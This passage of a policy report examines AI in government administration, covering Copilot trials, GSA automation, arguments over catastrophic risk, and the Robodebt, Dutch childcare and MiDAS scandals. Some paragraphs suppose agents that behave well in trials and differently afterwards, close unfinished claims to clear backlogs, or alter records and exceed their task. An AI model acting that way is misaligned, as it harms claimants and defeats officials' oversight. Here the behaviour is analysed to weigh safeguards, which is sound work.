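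The smallest of the three trials was the most careful about what counts as a saving. For the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), licence holders kept a diary for a week and recorded how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. If they threw the output away, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the department counted the time as a loss. This turned an apparent saving of 1.5 hours per image-generation task into a loss of half an hour. The saving on summarising research fell from 1.6 hours to 0.8, while the saving on drafting documents fell only from 1.5 hours to 1.3. The department had 1,000 licences but only 300 usable diaries, 82% of them from volunteers.

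It also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without, and had an analyst mark the results without knowing which were which:

| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Accuracy with (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
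| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

With so few people, differences in skill could explain much of this. The slides still show how a diary can overstate time savings, because it would have recorded nearly eight minutes saved on work that somebody would then have had to redo. Colleagues without licences had not noticed the pilot's participants getting more done, and the department found no robust evidence that the time savings improved productivity, although it had collected little data on the question.

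All three trials tested versions of Copilot from late 2024 and early 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. The time savings they measured are therefore an outdated guide to what AI can do, but they are more useful as evidence about offices, which have changed less.

Newer figures cover far more people in less detail. The UK government's *Civil Service People Survey 2025* (2026) received 343,961 replies in autumn 2025. In the median organisation, 27% of staff thought AI saved them an hour or more a week, a threshold well below the weekly total for someone saving 26 minutes a day. Among the main departments, the figure was highest at DSIT (57%) and lowest at the tax authority and the Department for Work and Pensions (both 22%). *People Survey 2025* (Dunton, 2026) reports just 6.5% for the Scottish courts service. So the departments that process most of the country's tax returns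 and benefit claims have gained less than the one that writes technology policy. These tools help most with documents, emails and meetings, which fits this pattern. It also means that the savings so far have largely come from work other than the transactions in the Turing estimate.

In the median organisation, 76% of staff thought AI was likely to change how they do their current job within five years.

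### Why saved minutes do not shorten the queue

If seventeen people each save 26 minutes a day, together they save about as much time as one full-time employee works. Their manager can't easily cut a job as a result, because the saved time is spread across all seventeen. In the Department for Work and Pensions trial, 89% of those asked said they spent the saved time on other work. Some of that work was valuable, such as projects they would not otherwise have reached, but it does not reduce the wage bill.

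Saving staff time does not necessarily speed up decisions. Suppose a disability claim takes 60 days: 45 waiting for a doctor's report, nearly 15 in a queue for an assessor, and one hour in which the assessor reads the file and writes the decision. If AI cuts the hour to 20 minutes, the claimant still waits about 60 days. The queue will shrink only if assessors use the 40 minutes saved to take more cases, and the claimant would still wait 45 days for the doctor's report.

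Old computer systems are another obstacle. *Adopt, Innovate, Transform* (Otto and Donaghy, 2026) surveyed 2,067 members of the FDA, a union for managers and professionals in public service. One complained of losing momentum "trying to fix broken systems or waiting for things to load". Among those who had not used AI to improve their team's work, a third said they lacked the right technology. Another respondent described needing a form, three conversations and perhaps three months to get permission to ask for a purchase. Training and clear rules seem to matter even more. 75% said the right technical training would make them more likely to introduce AI, and 71% said the same of clearer guidance. The union has an interest in showing that its members need investment rather than cuts, but these complaints are specific, and similar ones came up in the Copilot trials.

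Checking also uses up some of the time saved. One Copilot user at the Department for Work and Pensions had to recheck the tool's results and concluded that doing the job by hand would have been better. At the Department for Business and Trade, checking took longer than usual in about 30% of cases where people used Copilot for slides or code review, and less time than usual in about half the cases involving emails. A draft benefit refusal needs more checking than a draft email, so AI could save less time on casework than the time saved on writing suggests.

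Finally, work tends to expand to fill spare capacity, which Otto and Donaghy compare to an extra motorway lane that attracts more drivers. Some of the new demand comes from government's own mistakes, as when a confusing letter prompts a phone call and then an appeal. More could come from the public, because AI also makes applications easier to write.

None of these obstacles is permanent. New technology often lowers productivity while an organisation rearranges its work, and raises it afterwards. If that is happening now, the small gains of 2024 and 2025 are poor evidence of how large the gains will be in 2029.

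### Cuts that came before the automation

In the best-documented American case, staff cuts came before automation, the reverse of what one would expect if AI were causing the cuts. Government Executive (2025) reported that by July 2025 at least 2,100 employees of the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and manages buildings for other federal agencies, had accepted the Trump administration's offer to resign, and that the agency had laid off many of the technologists who might have automated their work. Stephen Ehikian, then the agency's head, said its new tools were "not about eliminating workers". SamSearch's *GSA Initiates AI Automation Program to Address Workforce Shortages*, a contracting-news summary, puts the fall in GSA's workforce at nearly 40% and describes the automation programme as a response to it.

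GSA's *Federal EOA Playbook* sets a "Million Hour Challenge" for the 2026 and 2027 financial years, with the goal of shifting a million hours "from low to high-value work". Reports often describe this as a plan to automate a million hours of work, but EOA stands for eliminate, optimise and automate, so an hour also counts if staff simplify a task or stop doing it. In June 2026 GSA's deputy head, Michael Lynch, reported about 400,000 hours from automation and another 500,000, more than half the total, from tasks that employees had suggested dropping or improving, according to Nextgov's *GSA's AI adoption is driving significant time savings, officials say* (2026).

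By 2020, GSA already had 65 simple software robots saving 200,000 hours a year, according to Route Fifty's *How GSA is driving RPA across government* (2020). While planning one of the first robots, the team realised it could "just stop doing the work".

A million hours is about 480 years of full-time work. Even if GSA saved that much every year, a generous reading of a two-year target, it would replace the work of fewer than a quarter of the 2,100 people who took the resignation offer. Automation on this scale is too small to have caused the cuts or to make up for them.

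Lynch wants staff to use some of the freed time to improve procurement, according to Washington Technology's *GSA No. 2 talks ‘million hours challenge,’ scaling agency AI efforts* (2026). GSA's *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan* shows the average lead time for purchases at the largest federal agencies rising from 89 days in 2024 to 122 in 2025, before the Million Hour Challenge began. The plan doesn't give a cause, but it notes the inspector general's warning that GSA's purchasing arm lacks contracting staff. The target for 2027 is 99 days, still 10 days longer than in 2024.

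The Environmental Protection Agency and the Internal Revenue Service, which also lost many staff, have announced plans to rebuild capacity through AI, according to Guava News' *GSA aims to automate 1 million work hours* (2026), a summary of a Federal News Network report. Otto and Donaghy think losing staff before adopting AI is the wrong order, because the remaining staff are too busy to redesign anything and the people who understood the old process have left. They want governments to spend more at first, keep the staff, and cut costs once the new systems are stable. An agency that cuts staff first will also find it harder to abandon software that works poorly, because it no longer has the people to do the job by hand.

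In Britain the cause of any cuts may be harder to identify. The chancellor wants to reduce running costs by 15% by the end of the decade and has suggested that the civil service could shrink by 10,000 people. In the year to March 2025, 38,610 people left the civil service, so the government could make that cut by not replacing about a quarter of one year's leavers. Nobody would need to be laid off, and ministers could credit AI for the cut whether or not it had taken over any of the work.

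### What would speed adoption up

By 2029 most office staff in rich countries' governments will probably use AI for drafting and searching. At GSA the share of staff who used it regularly rose from about 15% to 70% between early 2025 and June 2026. AI will probably automate whole cases much less evenly, and three things could speed this up.

More capable agents could speed up adoption. Copilot users have to copy its answers into other systems themselves, whereas an agent could work through the same screens as a human clerk. An agency could then automate work that relies on an old database without replacing the database first. A survey of federal technology leaders described by Government Executive found growing interest in agents and more pilots, but also gaps in governance, data and oversight. Adoption could also speed up without further progress in AI, if agencies caught up with what companies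 already use. GSA's current head, Edward Forst, said in June 2026 that government was behind the curve on technology, according to FedScoop's *GSA playing catch-up with industry on AI and tech, agency head says* (2026).

Budget pressure also encourages departments to automate. British spending plans assume that public-sector productivity will rise by 2.3% by 2028–29, which Otto and Donaghy call highly ambitious. Once the Treasury has counted on a saving, a department that delays automation has to find the money elsewhere. That gives managers a reason to deploy a system before they know whether it works, and to report how many hours it saved rather than whether it improved decisions.

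A crisis could cause the largest and fastest increase in AI's administrative work. Straub and colleagues' list included many services that had not existed a few years earlier, some of them created because of Covid-19 and Brexit. A new emergency payment has no old computer system to work around and no experienced staff to run it, and it may attract a million applicants in its first week. A government in that position in 2028 would be strongly tempted to let agents process the claims, with very little time to test them. This is a good reason to try agents beforehand on small schemes, where officials can still take over the cases if something goes wrong.

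## The case that administrative AI poses no catastrophic risk

The case that administrative AI cannot cause a catastrophe comes mostly from people writing about AI in general. Its fullest source is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in control. A shorter and earlier source is *Why I'm Optimistic About Near-Term AI Risk*, which appeared in May 2022 on LessWrong, a forum whose members worry a good deal about AI. Applied to government offices, the argument comes down to six premises:

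1. Each task is narrow and low in stakes.
2. Government adopts AI slowly enough to learn from its mistakes.
3. Officials check the output.
4. People can appeal against wrong decisions, and the government can repay them.
5. A fault stays within one office.
6. The system cannot act beyond its task.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not hold all six as stated. They doubt that officials can usefully approve every decision, and they worry about many systems sharing one model. They leave out military AI. They aim to describe the median outcome and do not estimate the probability of the worst ones. A catastrophe would presumably be unlikely, so a forecast of the median outcome could be right even if there is some chance of disaster.

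### An optimistic forecast from 2022

The LessWrong post argued that fairly simple models could already do many different tasks, so companies could build useful products without sophisticated and possibly dangerous agents. It predicted that companies would distil large general models into smaller ones that each did one job and were easier to audit, and that industries would adopt them slowly. It concluded that AI would not pose a high existential risk, meaning a risk to humanity's survival or long-term future, for 10 to 20 years, though the tools would gain autonomy and might eventually become dangerous.

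Readers objected that many narrow services acting together could do serious harm without any single agent in charge. One pointed out that a model trained only to predict can behave like an agent once somebody turns its outputs into actions and feeds the results back in. A reader who agreed with the post about when transformative AI would arrive still put existential risk at perhaps 20% if it arrived within ten years.

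More than four of those years have passed. Adoption has been uneven, much as the post expected, but agencies have bought general-purpose models such as Gemini and Copilot on a large scale, and developers now build agents out of LLMs. The post's reasoning still applies to a fixed-rule benefits program or a scoring system, but it is much less reassuring about an agent that can change records.

### Narrow tasks and slow adoption

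The claim about low stakes (premise 1) is most convincing when applied to tasks rather than fields of government. Laws often label a field such as benefits or hiring as high-risk, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that risk may vary more between tasks within a field, from reading the characters on a form to deciding the claim, than between fields. Most steps in a benefits claim are closer to reading the form, and if a voice bot mishears a postcode, for example, the result is a delay.

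By the same reasoning, some routine tasks are dangerous. Drafting is clerical work, but a missing clause in a gas-pipeline rule could kill people. Misreading someone's pension at a step that looks harmless can lead to a refusal. Premise 1 is therefore true of most administrative tasks, but the few exceptions need some other protection.

The evidence for slow adoption (premise 2) is better. Narayanan and Kapoor draw on a list of about 50 systems that make decisions about people by using machine learning to predict what they will do or what will happen to them. The predictions include crime, insurance risk and child maltreatment. Most of the systems used regression, a decades-old statistical method that gives each input a weight people can inspect, with a fairly small number of hand-picked inputs. Few used more complex methods, and none used transformers, the type of model behind LLMs.

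Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason for this lag, because a complex model can pass its tests and then fail in use. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One input was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The tool seemed accurate on past records because it relied partly on the doctors' own conclusions. In hospitals, where it had to warn doctors before they reached a conclusion, it missed two-thirds of cases. A fraud-detection model trained on old benefit files could fail in the same way if one input recorded whether an investigator had opened a case.

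The list is less useful for judging LLMs because it dates from 2023 and covers only predictions about individuals, whereas government offices first used LLMs to draft, search and summarise. A system that uses a simple method can also be unsafe, as the arithmetic behind Robodebt showed. Still, the list is good evidence that organisations have been slow to hand consequential decisions to models that nobody can inspect.

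History also supports premise 2. Factory owners needed nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electricity because they first had to redesign their factories around production lines. Widespread use can be shallow. One study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, rejects the idea that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. Each side can cite evidence from government so far. Chatbots have spread quickly through American agencies, but few governments have given a date for letting AI agents handle whole cases.

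### Checks, appeals and limits

Governments usually offer the reassurance that an official reviews what the system produces (premise 3). Narayanan and Kapoor have little faith in this if it means approving every output. Such a rule removes most of the benefit of automation, so they expect the reviewer to become a "rubber stamp" or a less safe system to win out. They prefer methods from engineering and computer security. In a housing-benefit office these might work as follows:

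- **Audit:** before launch and every few months afterwards, staff decide a sample of claims by hand and compare the results.
- **Circuit breaker:** the system stops sending refusals if it produces three times the usual number in a day.
- **Fail-safe:** if the software breaks down, tenants go on receiving last month's amount.
- **Least privilege:** the system can read pension records but cannot alter them or see bank details.
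- **Reversible actions:** whenever the system changes a field it keeps the old value, so an officer can restore it.

This is a stronger version of premise 3. Officials control the system as a whole and look at individual cases when something seems wrong.

It is difficult to get agencies to use AI cautiously. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to provide much of the pressure, with regulation where the market falls short. They cite self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo did well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its unit. A benefits agency doesn't face this competition, because its claimants cannot move to a safer provider. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast cars with social media, where it is hard to trace a harm to a product and regulators have been slow to act. Administrative errors seem to fall somewhere in between. A tenant knows that the council has refused her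 claim, but she may never learn that software misread her pension.

The clearest difference between a bad decision and a plane crash is that a bad decision can be appealed and the money repaid (premise 4). A wrong refusal involves a named claimant and a sum of money, and it leaves a file, so the council can work out what it owed and pay it. This protects people who realise that something has gone wrong and can afford to wait.

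Premise 5, that a fault stays within one office, is somewhat plausible because agencies tend to run separate systems under separate laws. Narayanan and Kapoor make the much weaker claim that accidents from careless adoption would be felt mainly within one country. They also warn that if many applications rely on the same model, an attacker can exploit one weakness in all of them, as worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Whether premise 5 holds will depend a good deal on what agencies buy and from how many suppliers.

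Narayanan and Kapoor base their case for premise 6, that a system cannot act beyond its task, on how organisations adopt technology. A system has to do well at unimportant work before anybody trusts it with important work. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Similarly, if an agent cleared a backlog by closing unfinished claims, officials would probably notice on a small grant scheme before any minister let it run a national one.

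That argument is weaker if a system can behave well during a trial and differently afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They treat it as an engineering problem and note that developers can examine a model's internals, which gives them an advantage.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its users' intentions with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research can help to find out. They think it resembles the asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or not, and further measurements settled the matter. An estimate that nuclear war has a 10% chance of happening in the next decade is different, because no measurement now could settle it. The possibility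 that the risk of misalignment is zero is a good reason to fund the research, which Narayanan and Kapoor support, but a poor reason for an agency to act as if the risk were already known to be zero. The AI Futures Project objects to giving such risks a lower priority.

### The restatement of November 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have since restated their position with Rishi Bommasani, while announcing a research organisation called STABL. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They still think the pace of change will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* had already put this causal account at the core of the thesis, ahead of any particular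 prediction.

Kapoor and colleagues want more people to take seriously both AI's potential and the obstacles to its effects. This position is the "missing quadrant" of a chart with one axis for each. Many heads of AI companies, and some of their fiercest critics, take only the potential seriously, while defenders of existing professions and procedures tend to take only the obstacles seriously.

Their position supports premise 2, but it is less reassuring about officials and appeals. They see institutions as an important source of stability, but think they need serious reform to remain one, and an appeals tribunal that needs such reform is a weak safeguard. They also want to reduce some of the obstacles. For example, they ask how drug testing could become faster once AI has sped up drug discovery. A government that asked the same question about benefits might well remove delays that count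 as protection under premise 2.

They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If that gap lasts, agents will be ready to calculate pensions before they are ready to weigh objections to a new rule. This offers only limited reassurance, because one fault in a pensions office can affect millions of people.

### How the premises fit together

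The premises are meant to work in layers. Suppose an agency decides a million claims a year using software that gets 2% of them wrong. Officials catch 60% of the errors, and half of the remaining victims win an appeal:

1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 4,000 wrong decisions left standing

If officials caught nothing and nobody appealed, the number would be 20,000. That would be a scandal, but not mass death or a lasting loss of control over the government. For ordinary, scattered errors, the conclusion holds even if premises 3 and 4 are both false.

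The multiplication assumes that the layers fail independently, but they will not if the officer and the appeal reviewer rely on the same LLM summary. Appeals can also put things right only while faults stay fairly small, so premise 4 depends on premise 5. If a shared fault produced 500,000 wrong refusals in a week and one claimant in five appealed, a tribunal that can hear 5,000 cases a month would need 20 months to hear the 100,000 appeals.

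| Premise | What it limits | Can the argument do without it? | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Low stakes | Severity | Yes, if harm stays contained and reversible | Above |
| 2. Slow adoption | Harm done before anyone learns | Yes, if premises 4 to 6 hold | Above |
| 3. Officials check | Errors that take effect | Yes, for scattered errors | *Whether human review and legal rules catch the errors* |
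| 4. Appeal and repayment | How long harm lasts | Only while faults are small | *Whether human review and legal rules catch the errors* |
| 5. One office | Spread | No | *Whether a single failure can spread across government* |
| 6. Within its task | What the system can do at all | No | *Whether AI agents given paperwork stay within their task* |

Premise 6 matters most for agents, because an agent that exceeds its task can defeat the other safeguards. It could stop a payment before an official reviews it, alter the record an appeal depends on, or access another office's database. The premise is almost trivially true for a fixed-rule program.

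Slow adoption provides some protection, but only temporarily. *ai is not normal technology*, a critical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI an ordinary technology. That seems logically right, but even temporary protection is useful over a period that ends in 2029.

If one of the argument's premises is false, there is one less reason to rule out a catastrophe, but a catastrophe may still be unlikely.

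The six premises also don't cover a leader who uses obedient systems to stay in office illegally. The software would not need to make a mistake, spread a fault or exceed its task. Narayanan and Kapoor list concentration of power, mass surveillance and democratic backsliding among the "systemic" risks, which they think matter far more than the catastrophic ones if AI is a normal technology. They think these systemic risks are unlikely to be existential. But if a lasting loss of society's control over its government counts as a catastrophe, some of the risks they call systemic are catastrophic, and part of the disagreement is about what "catastrophic" means.

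### How safeguards harden

A separate argument for administrative AI, which does not depend on any of the six premises, is that delay and excessive caution may do more harm than they prevent. *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (Pahlka, 2024) makes the administrative part of this argument. In it, Jennifer Pahlka, a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, examines what happens to a reasonable rule as it passes down a hierarchy.

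Her main example is the federal information security law, FISMA. Technical teams are supposed to choose the security measures that suit their system from a list of about 300, but managers often make them implement all 300. Officials at several levels must approve a launch, and most of them cannot judge which measures matter. Requiring everything is the safest choice for each official, because they would have to explain any skipped measure if something went wrong. One refusal is enough to block a shorter list. Even if six officials each independently had a 90% chance of accepting it, the chance that all six would is about 53% (0.9^6). Implementing the full list can add months or years to a project and takes time away from testing, so the software may end up less secure.

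Pahlka expected the same thing to happen to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The order called for public consultation, studies of the effects on different groups, and ways for people to appeal or opt out, all of which she found reasonable in principle. But the usual federal process for consulting the public on a rule takes four years on average, by which time the AI system would be long out of date. Older safeguards would also hinder the studies. When agencies had to make similar assessments under an earlier order, 21 of 25 reported serious problems with data, largely because of laws that protect privacy and limit form-filling.

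Some of the results would be absurd. The Postal Service has used a form of AI to read handwritten addresses since the 1960s, and it is not obvious how anyone could opt out. One policymaker has already told health researchers that certain programmes could not use "algorithms", which would have ruled out basic mathematics.

Pahlka accepts that AI in government needs constraints, but argues that safe use depends more on capable staff than on finely tuned rules. In 2020 she worked on the crisis in California's unemployment office. Of its roughly 5,000 staff, a handful understood parts of its computer systems, and nobody understood how the parts worked together. The office had by then spent eleven years trying to buy replacement systems. Staff in that position could not supervise an AI system well, whatever the rules were.

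She has long experience inside government, and her cases explain the mechanism well, but they cannot show how often safeguards harden in this way. She wrote before President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Since then, agencies have been pushed to hurry, as DOGE's deregulation tool and the Transportation Department's 20-minute drafts show. The mechanism may well be the same, because in both cases staff could protect themselves by accepting the default their superiors had chosen. Under FISMA, an official who wants to leave out a security measure has to justify the omission, just as housing officials had to justify keeping a regulation.

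Narayanan and Kapoor see dangers in governments adopting AI too quickly or too slowly. New York City released a chatbot that told businesses to break the law, and mistakes like that reduce public trust in government. But people already ask commercial chatbots about taxes and welfare because governments offer so little of this help themselves. If agencies move too slowly, private companies may take over basic public functions with less accountability.

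### A government too weak to respond

Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) goes further and treats slow adoption as a possible cause of catastrophe. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, worries that the US government is falling behind the companies it has to oversee. A government without good tools and technical staff might be unable to check whether a new model is safe, respond to a pandemic or stop companies from releasing AI that nobody can control. Forethought lists great-power war and human disempowerment by advanced AI among the possible results.

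It also argues against waiting because companies and agencies that use AI well could gain influence over those that don't, which would weaken democratic oversight. It adds that a government that delays may later adopt AI in a panic after a conspicuous failure. By then the systems would be more capable and harder to test, and fewer companies might be selling them, so agencies would have less bargaining power.

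None of this supports the claim that administrative AI is harmless. Forethought warns that whoever controls a government's AI could use it to subvert democracy, that automated systems could interact in unpredictable ways or escape control, and that rival countries could respond by racing to automate. Its argument is easier to follow as a sum:

total risk = risk from a government too weak to act + risk from the AI it uses

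Faster adoption reduces the first term and increases the second. People who accept all six premises set the second term at zero, so the fastest possible adoption looks best to them. Forethought does not set it at zero, so it recommends steady adoption and measures that reduce both terms, such as hiring technical staff and repairing old data systems. It also recommends clear limits on what agencies may automate, backup systems with qualified people who can step in, and teams of outside experts ready to help if a crisis forces the government to hurry.

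Readers who commented on the piece online objected that it offered no evidence for its claim that gradual adoption is much safer than rapid expansion. The author replied that this was among the points they felt surest of, but agreed that more analysis would help. Readers also objected that government contracts would bring AI companies more revenue and so speed up the development of dangerous systems. The author thought the effect would be small, since private customers and investors provide most of the money.

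A more serious objection was that the United States lacks good AI regulation because politicians are unwilling to pass it, and more competent offices would not change that. The author replied that good regulation needs both political will and competence, and that the government was not on course to become competent enough. The reply is fair, but it supports a narrower programme than the title suggests. The argument applies most to agencies that test models, defend computer networks or enforce export controls. A tool that drafts housing-benefit letters does little to help anyone test a frontier model, except perhaps by giving some officials experience of buying and supervising AI.

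Critics also feared that a government dependent on AI would become reluctant to restrict it. They compared this with Microsoft Office, which is so embedded in government work that banning it would be very difficult even if it proved dangerous. The author took the worry seriously but expected the problem to be worse if agencies had no expertise of their own or relied on a single supplier. Expertise would help officials recognise a dangerous model, but if the law required the pensions office to switch that model off, the office would still need another way to pay next month's pensions.

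## The case that the main danger is wrongful decisions on a large scale

Many welfare-rights campaigners and administrative lawyers worry less about sudden disaster than about an agency using an automated system to make the same wrongful decision about thousands of people before anyone stops it. *AI and Government Workers* (Shorey, 2025), a report for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive American think tank, cites practitioners and researchers who warn that wrongly refusing benefits can be a matter of life and death for people who depend on them.

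Lawyers also worry about the effect on the agency. In *Challenges of the Chainsaw Approach to Public Sector Automation*, published in The Regulatory Review, the law professor Michael Karanicolas argues that a court ruling that one AI-based enforcement action was unlawful could cast legal doubt on years of enforcement that relied on the same system.

The best evidence for this view comes from scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan. Only the Dutch scandal involved machine learning, which explains just part of what went wrong there.

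### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019 the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The scheme, which the press named Robodebt, compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records covered much longer periods, so the agency spread the income evenly over the whole period, which is called income averaging.

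Suppose a woman works for the first half of the tax year and earns $26,000. She then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. A year has 26 fortnights:

actual income = $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then $0 in each of 13 fortnights

averaged income = $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 in every fortnight

She correctly reported no income while she was on benefits, but the average makes it look as if she hid $1,000 a fortnight. Assume a simplified benefit of $550 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100. The supposed overpayment is then:

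0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) × 13 = $5,850

She owes nothing, and she would get a letter demanding $5,850.

Averaging is reliable only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an expert who wrote a report for the official inquiry points out that steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. People who claim benefits for part of a year have, almost by definition, had a change in income.

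The agency had matched its records against tax data for years before Robodebt. The older system found about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year, but staff had time to investigate only about 20,000. Robodebt could send 20,000 notices a week. The shortage of staff had limited how many people a bad method could affect, and automation removed that limit.

It also left people to prove that they owed nothing. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes letters that did not explain how or why a debt had arisen and, for certain periods, gave no phone number. People had to submit payslips and bank statements online. A summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), says some of the supposed overpayments dated from the 2010–11 financial year, so the payslips could be six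 years old or more. The agency deducted money from current benefits. People who had left the benefit system and did not respond could face debt collectors and lose their tax refunds, according to the inquiry's account, reprinted by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023).

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, noted that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued it for almost three more years. Some people won their appeals. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The agency accepted those results but kept sending letters to everyone else. It stopped relying on averages only in November 2019, when the government conceded a case in the Federal Court.

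In 2020 the government reduced all debts based on averaging to zero. It had wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 of the 433,000 victims, according to The New Daily (2023). The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. Some of the difference may come from counting debts rather than people, since one person could receive several. In 2021 a court approved a settlement worth about $1.8 billion, most of it refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025, ten years after the scheme began, the government agreed to pay another $475 million in compensation.

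Robodebt did not even save money. By September 2019 the government had spent $606 million on the scheme and collected $785 million, nearly all of which it later had to return.

### The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal

The Dutch tax office pays childcare benefit in advance, and parents cover the rest of the cost. For years the office applied an all-or-nothing rule. If a family with €10,000 of childcare costs received €8,000 in benefit and could prove it had paid only €1,800 of the remaining €2,000, the office could demand the whole €8,000 back. A missing signature could have the same result. The office also often refused instalment plans to parents it considered deliberate offenders, and it treated a large debt as one sign of deliberate offending.

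From 2013 the tax office used a model trained on past cases to give each application a risk score, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority later found that using this input was unlawful and discriminatory. Officials could see the score but not the reasons for it, so they had little to guide their checks beyond the score itself.

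Machine learning helped to select some of the families, but it played no part in many cases. When investigators suspected a childminding agency of fraud, they sometimes stopped payments to all the parents who used it. People wrote the all-or-nothing rule that ruined families, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019. *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), the report of the parliamentary committee that investigated the affair, blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts.

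The government resigned in January 2021. The authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000. Many waited years for a full assessment of their losses.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. The system wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud in its first two years, according to Blake's Newsweek article *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, which draws on the investigative outlet Proof News. The state reviewed 22,000 of the fraud findings and concluded that 93% involved no fraud.

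*Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court decision, sets out the claimants' account of how the system worked. MiDAS compared the weekly income people reported with the quarterly earnings their employers reported. Michigan had independently made much the same mistake as Australia, because MiDAS could spread those earnings over the whole quarter. A person who worked for six weeks and was unemployed for seven then seemed to have lied for seven weeks.

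The system then sent claimants a multiple-choice questionnaire, which asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. They had ten days to respond. Many never saw the questions, because the agency posted them to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended. If a claimant didn't reply, MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud without an official looking at the case. The penalty could be four times the overpayment, on top of repayment, so a supposed overpayment of $2,000 could become a demand for $10,000 plus interest. The agency could collect the money from wages and tax refunds.

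The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and had refunded about $21 million by 2017. People who wanted compensation for other harms, such as bankruptcy, had to wait until 2022, when the state's Supreme Court ruled that they could sue for damages. The state then settled for $20 million.

| Scandal | Kind of system | People wronged | How long it ran | Who stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
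| Robodebt | Fixed rules | More than 400,000 | Over four years | The government, after conceding a court case |
| Dutch childcare benefit | Statistical scoring, together with a harsh law | More than 40,000 parents | More than ten years for the rule, about six for the model | The courts, parents, journalists and members of parliament |
| MiDAS | Fixed rules | About 40,000 | About two years | The agency, facing lawsuits and federal pressure |

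AI affects the risk of wrongful decisions, even though two of the three scandals needed only simple rules. In all three, officials chose a bad legal test and made citizens disprove the result, and software made this easy to repeat. An LLM might well have detected from the Australian woman's payslips that she had no job in the second half of the year, but that would not have helped much if her government had instructed it to treat the average as proof. Better AI removes some mistakes in reading evidence, but it also makes it easier to apply a bad test to more people.

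### Why most fraud flags can be wrong

Even a fair and fairly accurate system can accuse far more honest people than dishonest ones, simply because most people are honest. Suppose an agency has one million claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. Its software catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claims:

true flags = 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.90 = 9,000

false flags = 1,000,000 × 0.99 × 0.05 = 49,500

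Only 9,000 of the 58,500 flags, or about 15%, are correct. The other 49,500 people flagged are innocent, even though a salesman could truthfully say that the software catches 90% of fraud and clears 95% of honest claims.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common fraud is. If 10% of claims were fraudulent, the same software would produce 90,000 true flags and 45,000 false ones, so two-thirds of the flags would be correct. An agency that tests its software on a group with unusually many suspicious cases can therefore get much better results in the test than when it scans the whole population. With 1% fraud, the agency would have to cut the share of legitimate claims it flags from 5% to about 0.9% for even half the flags to be correct.

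The flags are still useful. An official who picks claims at random would find fraud in one out of 100, while an official who follows the flags would find it in about 15 out of 100. The harm depends on what the agency does with each flag. If a trained officer spends an hour checking each one, the agency needs about 35 full-time staff, and an innocent claimant may never know about the check. If the agency instead penalizes every flagged claimant who doesn't object within ten days, it saves those 35 salaries but accuses 49,500 innocent people.

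That is a strong temptation for an agency short of money, and critics pay particular attention to who gains when a system says no.

### Medicare's experiment with paying for refusals

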